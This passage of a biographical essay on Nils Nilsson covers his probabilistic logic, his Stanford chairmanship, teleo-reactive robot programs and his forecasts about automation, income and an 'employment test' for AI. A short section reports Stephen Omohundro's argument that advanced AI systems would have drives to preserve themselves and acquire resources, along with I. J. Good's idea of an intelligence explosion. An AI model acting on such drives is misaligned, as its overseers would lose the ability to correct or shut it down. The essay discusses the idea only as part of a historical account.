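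Let P be "the battery is flat" and Q be "the car will not start". Suppose P has probability 0.8 and "if P then Q" has probability 0.9. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | If P then Q | Probability of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.7 |
| true | false | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | true | between 0 and 0.2 |
| false | false | true | the rest of the 0.2 |

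The second world must have probability 0.1, since it is the only one in which the rule fails. That leaves 0.7 for the first world, because the two together make up the 0.8 for P. The remaining 0.2 can be divided in any way between the last two worlds, so the given information only limits the probability that the car will not start to between 0.7 and 0.9. If a program needed a single number, Nilsson suggested choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most evenly spread one that fits the information. Here that distribution splits the 0.2 equally, which gives a probability of 0.8.

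The method shows what a set of beliefs leaves open, but it has two drawbacks. The number of worlds can double with every additional basic statement, so twenty unrelated statements produce more than a million. The probability of "if P then Q" is also different from the probability of Q when P is true, which in the example is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. The gap can be much larger. If the battery is flat only 1% of the time, "if P then Q" is at least 99% probable even when a flat battery has no effect on the car. An expert who says he is 90% sure of a rule probably means the probability of Q when P is true.

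Nilsson later acknowledged that others, including George Boole in the nineteenth century, had anticipated much of the idea. Most researchers instead adopted Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl was developing in the same years. These networks work directly with the second kind of probability and give single answers by assuming that many facts do not affect one another directly. Researchers have nevertheless continued to work on joining logic to probability.

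### Chairman at Stanford

In 1985 Nilsson left SRI to chair Stanford's computer science department. Departments rarely brought in a chairman from outside the university, but he was already well known as a lecturer. His first task was to oversee the department's move from the School of Humanities and Sciences to the School of Engineering. Stanford Magazine's *Engineer and Robotics Pioneer* (2019) reports that he also opened the department's degree to undergraduates. Daphne Koller, a professor in the department, recalled in the article that he had always wanted to make the subject accessible to a broad population.

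Colleagues remembered him as good at getting people to set aside their own interests. John Mitchell, chairman of the department in 2019, told Stanford Magazine that Nilsson urged junior professors to get to know each other over dinner and told them to "send me the bill".

He also telephoned applicants to tell them they had been admitted to Stanford's doctoral programme. One of them, Myers, was studying for an AI test from Nilsson's textbook when he called and thought it was a prank. She became his student and later wrote that he once had eighteen advisees because he could not bear to turn anyone down. Another of his students was Leslie Kaelbling, who became a prominent robotics researcher. Nilsson had been mentoring students well before he joined Stanford. Jean-Claude Latombe, who later chaired the department himself, told Stanford News that Nilsson invited him to SRI in the mid-1970s to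 work on his doctorate, then travelled to Grenoble to serve on the examining committee.

Nilsson's years as chairman overlapped with an "AI winter", when funding and interest fell sharply. In a 1989 oral history quoted by Axios, he responded to computer scientists who called AI's problems intractable because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. He said the problems might be intractable when posed that way, but "people do them". This is a fair reply to the claim that exponential growth rules out intelligent machines. However, people seldom find the best possible solution to such problems, so his argument supports methods that find good enough solutions rather than methods like A* that can guarantee the best one.

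Myers remembers Nilsson warning his students to finish their dissertations quickly because major breakthroughs would come within five years. By her reckoning, his prediction was a couple of decades too early, though he was right about the effect AI would eventually have.

Nilsson stepped down as chairman in August 1990 and became the first Kumagai Professor of Engineering. The IT History Society dates the professorship to 1990, while Fikes, in *Memorial Tributes*, says Nilsson held it from 1991 until he retired in 1995. The best evidence is for 1991, because *Guide to the Nils John Nilsson papers* (Chan, 2009) lists a file on a Kumagai dinner on 18 March 1991, the date of Nilsson's speech on becoming the first holder. Stanford may have established the professorship some months before filling it.

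In that speech, which Fikes quotes, Nilsson said engineers' creations had to work well and also be elegant and as simple as possible, because others would not learn or remember anything too complicated. The long use of STRIPS's simple way of describing actions supports his point.

### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson applied this standard to his last major line of research, robot control. By the late 1980s Brooks and others were arguing that robots should respond directly to their sensors instead of building a model of the world and planning with it. Nilsson wanted a robot that responded as quickly as theirs but still pursued a goal. According to Chan, his papers contain files from 1991 to 1999 on teleo-reactive programs and a 1990 precursor called Actnet. "Teleo" comes from the Greek for an end or goal.

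A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot checks the conditions continuously and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. This one makes a robot pick up a bar:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is holding the bar | Do nothing |
| The bar is between the open fingers of the gripper | Close the gripper |
| The robot is facing the bar | Move forward |
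| Always true | Turn |

The robot turns until it faces the bar, moves forward until the bar is between its fingers, and closes them. If somebody moves the bar to one side while the robot is approaching, the third condition becomes false and the robot immediately starts turning again. If somebody puts the bar straight into its gripper, the robot skips the earlier steps. The program needs no separate instructions for either event.

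The rules are ordered so that each action should normally make a condition higher in the list true, and the robot works its way up to the goal at the top. Shakey's Markov tables were ordered the same way, but Shakey chose a new action only when the last one had finished. A teleo-reactive action such as moving forward has no fixed end and continues only while its condition is the first true one in the list. An action can also be another teleo-reactive program. All the levels keep checking their conditions at the same time, so a change that matters to the overall task can interrupt a lower-level action.

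These programs depend heavily on the robot's sensors. If the robot wrongly detects that it is holding the bar, it stops and does nothing. It can also repeat a useless action forever, such as turning to look for a bar that has gone, unless the programmer has added a condition for giving up. A person also has to write the list of rules. Nilsson and his student Scott Benson worked on this problem by having an agent learn the effects of its actions and use them to plan new lists.

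Nilsson grew more interested in learning. Myers recalls him saying, around the time she graduated, that machine learning was the key to success in AI. Morgan Kaufmann had reissued *Learning Machines* in 1990, when neural networks were coming back into favour. His last general textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998), builds up a series of increasingly capable agents. The first only react to what they sense, and later ones remember, search, reason with logic, plan and communicate. Neural networks get an early chapter, and logic, the starting point of the 1987 textbook, comes about halfway through, which is evidence of how far his own view had moved. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had already organised a textbook around agents in 1995, and theirs became the standard one, so *A New Synthesis* had less effect on how AI was taught than *Principles* had.

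### Honours

AAAI made Nilsson one of its founding fellows in 1990. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave him its Neural Networks Pioneer Award in 1995, thirty years after the book that earned it. The citation, which the International Neural Network Society (INNS) reproduces, was for his contributions to the theory of perceptrons and learning machines. In 2003 the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its Award for Research Excellence for his pioneering work on systems "capable of planning and acting in the real world" (IJCAI, 2003).

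Nilsson received AAAI's Distinguished Service Award in 2005, the year Chan gives for the photographs of it in Nilsson's papers. *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put him in its Hall of Fame in 2011, and in 2017 the IEEE named Shakey a Milestone, which honoured the whole team. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences made him a foreign member, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science made him a fellow. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2018, when he was 85. Stanford News' *The National Academy of Engineering elects three Stanford faculty* listed A*, STRIPS and Shakey as his accomplishments. He had worked on all three with others at SRI before he was forty.

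## Writing on automation, jobs and human-level AI, 1983–2019

In August 1983, the month of his presidential address to AAAI, Nilsson began arguing publicly that AI would put most people out of work and that they should welcome it. He first raised the subject on a panel at IJCAI in Karlsruhe. The following week he raised it again at a meeting at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, which brought together researchers from East and West.

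In his paper for the meeting, Nilsson argued that within about fifty years machines would be able to do all or nearly all of the world's work, physical and mental. He also argued that at least one stable economic system could distribute what they produced without tying income to jobs, and that people could live rewarding lives without having to earn a living. The hardest part, he argued, would be moving from the present economy to the new one without causing hardship.

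Others at the meeting were less sure. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) includes summaries by Nilsson, Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex and Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University. Boden expected heavy losses of factory and clerical jobs and thought it unclear whether enough new jobs would replace them. Nagao expected AI to create more jobs than it removed, because microelectronics had caused little unemployment in Japan. He and Nilsson could both be right, since Nagao was discussing the near future and Nilsson the next fifty years.

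### The 1984 argument

Nilsson based his argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984), published in *AI Magazine*, on the premise that AI can in principle do whatever people can. He wrote that many AI scientists expected it to match and then overtake the human mind "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which would be by 2034.

Capable machines do not necessarily cause unemployment, because if automation makes goods cheaper, people may buy so many more of them that firms need as many workers as before. Nilsson thought this effect would eventually end because demand for goods and services is finite. He had also argued at the 1983 meeting that machines would do any new jobs that growth created.

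Nilsson called the pressure to automate the "law of reduction". Competing producers try to cut every cost of production, including human labour. A firm that keeps its workers when machines are cheaper has to charge more than its competitors or accept a lower profit.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $60 is labour. Automation repeatedly halves the labour cost while the other costs stay the same.

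| Labour cost | Other costs | Total cost | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $100 | 60% |
| $30 | $40 | $70 | 43% |
| $15 | $40 | $55 | 27% |
| $7.50 | $40 | $47.50 | 16% |

If hourly wages stay the same, each halving of labor cost per item means half as many hours of work per item, so the firm has to sell twice as many items to keep all its workers. The first halving lets it cut the price by 30%, which might attract many new buyers, but the third allows a cut of only 14%, and the number of items sold must still double. After three halvings, the firm would need to sell 800 items for every 100 it sold before, and its customers would have to spend $38,000 instead of $10,000.

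Customers can also spend their savings on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. Economies have absorbed most automation this way, and people in rich countries have kept finding new things to buy, so finite demand is the weakest part of Nilsson's argument. He did not really need that premise, because even unlimited demand creates few jobs if machines can also make the new products more cheaply than people can. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much machines will be able to do, and at what cost.

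As labour's share of income falls, more goes to the owners of machines and other capital. People who live on wages could then be poor in an economy that produces more than ever. Nilsson thought this explained much of the fear of automation, since he believed most people would rather do something other than their present jobs.

### Comparative advantage and Leontief's horses

Herbert Simon had started from a similar premise but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he expected that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years but that people would remain fully employed. He based the second expectation on comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

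Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 5 meals. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up two meals for every report it writes, while the person gives up five. If machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write reports and for people to cook.

However, comparative advantage can leave everyone with useful work at wages too low to live on. The machine could make the cook's five meals in fifteen minutes instead of an hour. If it costs $2 an hour to run, those meals cost 50 cents to make, so nobody has reason to pay the cook more than that for an hour's work.

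The best-known illustration of this danger came from the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared human workers to farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. Horses could still do some work, but it was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The comparison supports Nilsson's view if the machines are cheap as well as capable. It is limited, however, because people, unlike horses, can vote and own machines.

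Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* later suggested building robots whose relative skills differ from people's, so that comparative advantage would still apply. This would preserve the gains from trade, but it would not stop human wages from falling below the cost of living.

### Separating income from jobs

Nilsson based his remedies on his view that the real problems were income and the rewarding use of time. He proposed expanding government transfers and spreading the ownership of capital more widely, so that people would receive some of the income the machines produced. He thought public works could provide jobs during the transition, but that governments should stop treating full employment as a goal.

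The essay cited James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards. In 1976 Albus had proposed a national fund that would invest in automated industry and pay every citizen a dividend.

Nilsson objected to permanent make-work because it requires people to do unnecessary and usually unpleasant work to receive an income. He opposed slowing AI for a similar reason, arguing that it would preserve toil for the sake of wages when a better economic system could provide the income without the toil. A country that slowed down alone would also face competition from countries that did not.

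Five readers responded in *Letters to the Editor* (1985). Robert Park of Fairborn, Ohio, doubted that a machine would ever learn a language as a small child does, by listening and watching. Nilsson answered that he would not want to bet on any such barrier. Language models have since become fluent, though they learn from far more words than a child hears.

David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania made a stronger objection. He argued that after fifty years of automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, although automation had ruined the lives of some of those it displaced. He also asked how often factory workers had been allowed to vote on whether to automate. Nilsson replied that the election was "rigged" if workers could choose only between keeping a dull job and losing both the job and its income. He thought they should also be able to choose automation with an income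 that did not depend on work.

Nilsson did not respond to Drager's point about employment. He could have said that earlier machines replaced only some human abilities, so workers could move to jobs that needed other abilities, whereas sufficiently capable AI would leave few such jobs. That answer is reasonable, but it means that decades of rising employment would not disprove his forecast.

Joop Schopman of Utrecht accepted that high technology would cause enormous unemployment but doubted the remedies. He expected the owners of automated factories to move to tax havens rather than pay for everyone else, so no country could solve the problem alone. Nilsson replied only that Schopman seemed to have no solutions of his own. This was a poor answer, because the plan depended on funding the transfers. A fund like Albus's would be less vulnerable to owners moving away, since it would own shares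 in the factories instead of relying entirely on taxing their owners.

Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida warned that producing more goods would use up minerals and pollute the planet. Nilsson agreed that these problems were just as serious as the ones he had discussed. He denied having claimed that the world's most pressing need was more goods for less toil. His point was that AI would lead to unemployment and that this "wasn't necessarily bad in itself".

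### From tool users to the employment test

The forecast depended on AI becoming general, but most researchers in the 1980s and early 1990s were building specialised programs. Nilsson argued in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that the field was about to return to its original goal of general, humanlike competence. General programs would use specialised ones as tools, as people do. He called such systems "habile", meaning skilful. Today's AI agents do something similar when they use a search engine or a calculator.

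The following year he proposed a test for a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to perform any task the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, including tasks its programmers had not anticipated. It would also have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

In 2005 he extended this idea to the whole economy. His article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. His examples were 22 jobs from a government list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, dishwasher, computer programmer and marriage counsellor.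 Foresight Institute quotes his reply to colleagues who might think the test far too difficult: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, called the employment test "even more demanding" than requiring a robot to earn a university degree. The employment test is better than Turing's because it measures useful work instead of the ability to deceive a judge and because it can record partial progress.

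Nilsson's employment test is hard to apply because the result depends on how jobs are weighted. If every job title counts equally, automating the work of fewer than 2,000 American geographers counts as much as automating that of more than three million retail salespeople. Weighting jobs by number of workers or by wages would give different results. Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them, so a fixed list soon goes out of date.

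Nilsson thought that using a separate program for each job was the wrong approach, although it could pass the test in principle. He wanted a single "educable" system that would start with extensive built-in abilities and then learn or be taught new jobs. In 1950, Turing had similarly proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it. Nilsson also cited Minsky's 1961 advice to give a learning system a series of gradually harder problems.

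Systems that learn have indeed gone much further than programs written by hand for each occupation. Developers first train them on enormous collections of text and other data, which has little in common with a child's early education, and later teach them particular kinds of work.

Nilsson became more cautious about when human-level AI would arrive. In *Routes to the Summit*, a talk abstract from about 2006, he wrote that reaching it might take "another fifty years or longer", which moved the date from the 2030s to the 2050s or beyond. In his slides for a Stanford class, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), he wrote that researchers were doing little work towards the goal. The slides ended with a chart, credited to Peter Hart, in which AI matched progressively younger people: a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005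 and, at some unknown date, a 10-year-old child. The chart illustrated that expert judgement had proved easier to automate than abilities every child has.

### *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* and loss of control

In 2009 Nilsson finished *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a history for general readers as well as specialists. In its last chapter he returned to human-level AI, which he now expected "probably" sometime this century. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had argued that human-level AI was a poor goal because the world already has plenty of human minds. Nilsson replied that researchers would pursue it anyway, partly to understand the brain and partly because businesses would always want something cheaper than human workers.

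Nilsson wrote much less about machines escaping human control than about jobs. The book quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later in the chapter, Nilsson asks, but does not answer, whether people will have built a social order that will "preclude these machines fighting us and each other".

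Nilsson then turned to Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that advanced systems would have drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve their other goals. Omohundro therefore thought it critical to build human values into these systems from the beginning. Nilsson called these concerns valid but said people would first have to agree on what human values are, which would be difficult because disagreements about them often lead to wars. He did not discuss how engineers could make a machine adopt the agreed values.

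Nilsson wrote in the book that building a machine that could do what the brain does would be a great feat of science, "well worth the risk". He meant the risk he had just described, that AI researchers might lose their respectability. The phrase is easy to misread as a reference to humanity losing control, because a few pages earlier he had quoted the physician Lewis Thomas, who called the prospect of machines taking over "absolutely hideous".

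He was more definite about other dangers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued that computers should never act as judges or psychiatrists, even if they could. Nilsson thought that if machines could judge with human compassion and wisdom, there was no reason to stop them. He thought the real danger, apart from antisocial uses such as war, was giving machines tasks before they were competent to do them. He also warned that fewer and fewer people understood the technologies society relied on.

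In *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The ‘AI Winter’* (August 2015), Faggella reported Nilsson's joke that people used to complain that AI wasn't good enough and now sometimes complained that it was too good. Faggella linked the remark to warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but quoted nothing showing that Nilsson shared their fears. In these writings and interviews, Nilsson neither predicted that machines would escape human control nor ruled it out.

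### Jobs again

Nilsson's next book, *Understanding Beliefs* (2014), is a short guide to how people form beliefs and how they should test them. He argued that all beliefs should remain tentative, that people can express their confidence as probabilities, and that the best protection against "belief traps" is criticism from others. He only partly met this standard in his own forecast about jobs, because he changed the date but never gave up the conclusion.

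In 2015 he restated the forecast in *The Future of Work*, for the magazine *Pacific Standard*. Experts had always said that automation creates more jobs than it destroys, but Nilsson answered that "this time really is different". New jobs would appear, but machines would be able to do many of those too. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education. He acknowledged that some people feared "existential threats to humanity" from AI, but said that his own concern was employment.

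Nilsson was less optimistic in this essay than in the one from 1984. He still favoured transfers and share ownership for all citizens, and he suggested shorter working weeks. But he thought nobody had found a good answer to unemployment caused by automation, and he doubted that American politics could deliver the necessary changes. He expected rebuilding roads and schools to help only until machines could do that work too. He hoped that people without jobs would study, volunteer or take up crafts, but feared that some would turn to drugs and crime.

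The economist Robin Hanson had offered a more hopeful picture, which Nilsson quoted in *Quest*. Hanson compared automation to a rising sea that gradually covers the tasks machines do best. Workers lose those tasks, but the remaining ones become more valuable because cheap machine work complements them. If machines eventually took over every task, wages could fall too low to live on. A small part of the new wealth would be enough to keep everyone comfortable, but people without capital would benefit only if somebody gave them a share.

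Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, developed this concern in "The Turing Trap" (2022). He argued that AI designed to imitate people makes them easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. In his view, AI that helps people do new things keeps their labour valuable. He also pointed out that automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and tunics without work, but no modern medicine.

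This is a good objection to treating the employment test as a goal. It is weaker against Nilsson's forecast, because Brynjolfsson himself thinks companies have too much incentive to replace workers, partly because the US taxes labour more heavily than capital. His point about bargaining power also exposes a weakness in Nilsson's remedies. Workers will find it harder to win a share of the machines' output once employers no longer need them, which is a reason to spread ownership early.

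Two recent measures come close to Nilsson's test. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations and asks experienced professionals to compare AI work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in about 48% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them in October 2025, but that result is more than a year old and is weak evidence of what the latest agents can do. The gap between the two early results suggests that doing a well-defined task is much easier than completing a whole project, and completing a project is closer to what Nilsson meant by doing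 a job. Both measures leave out physical work, which makes up most of at least eight of his 22 sample jobs, including dishwasher and roofer's helper.
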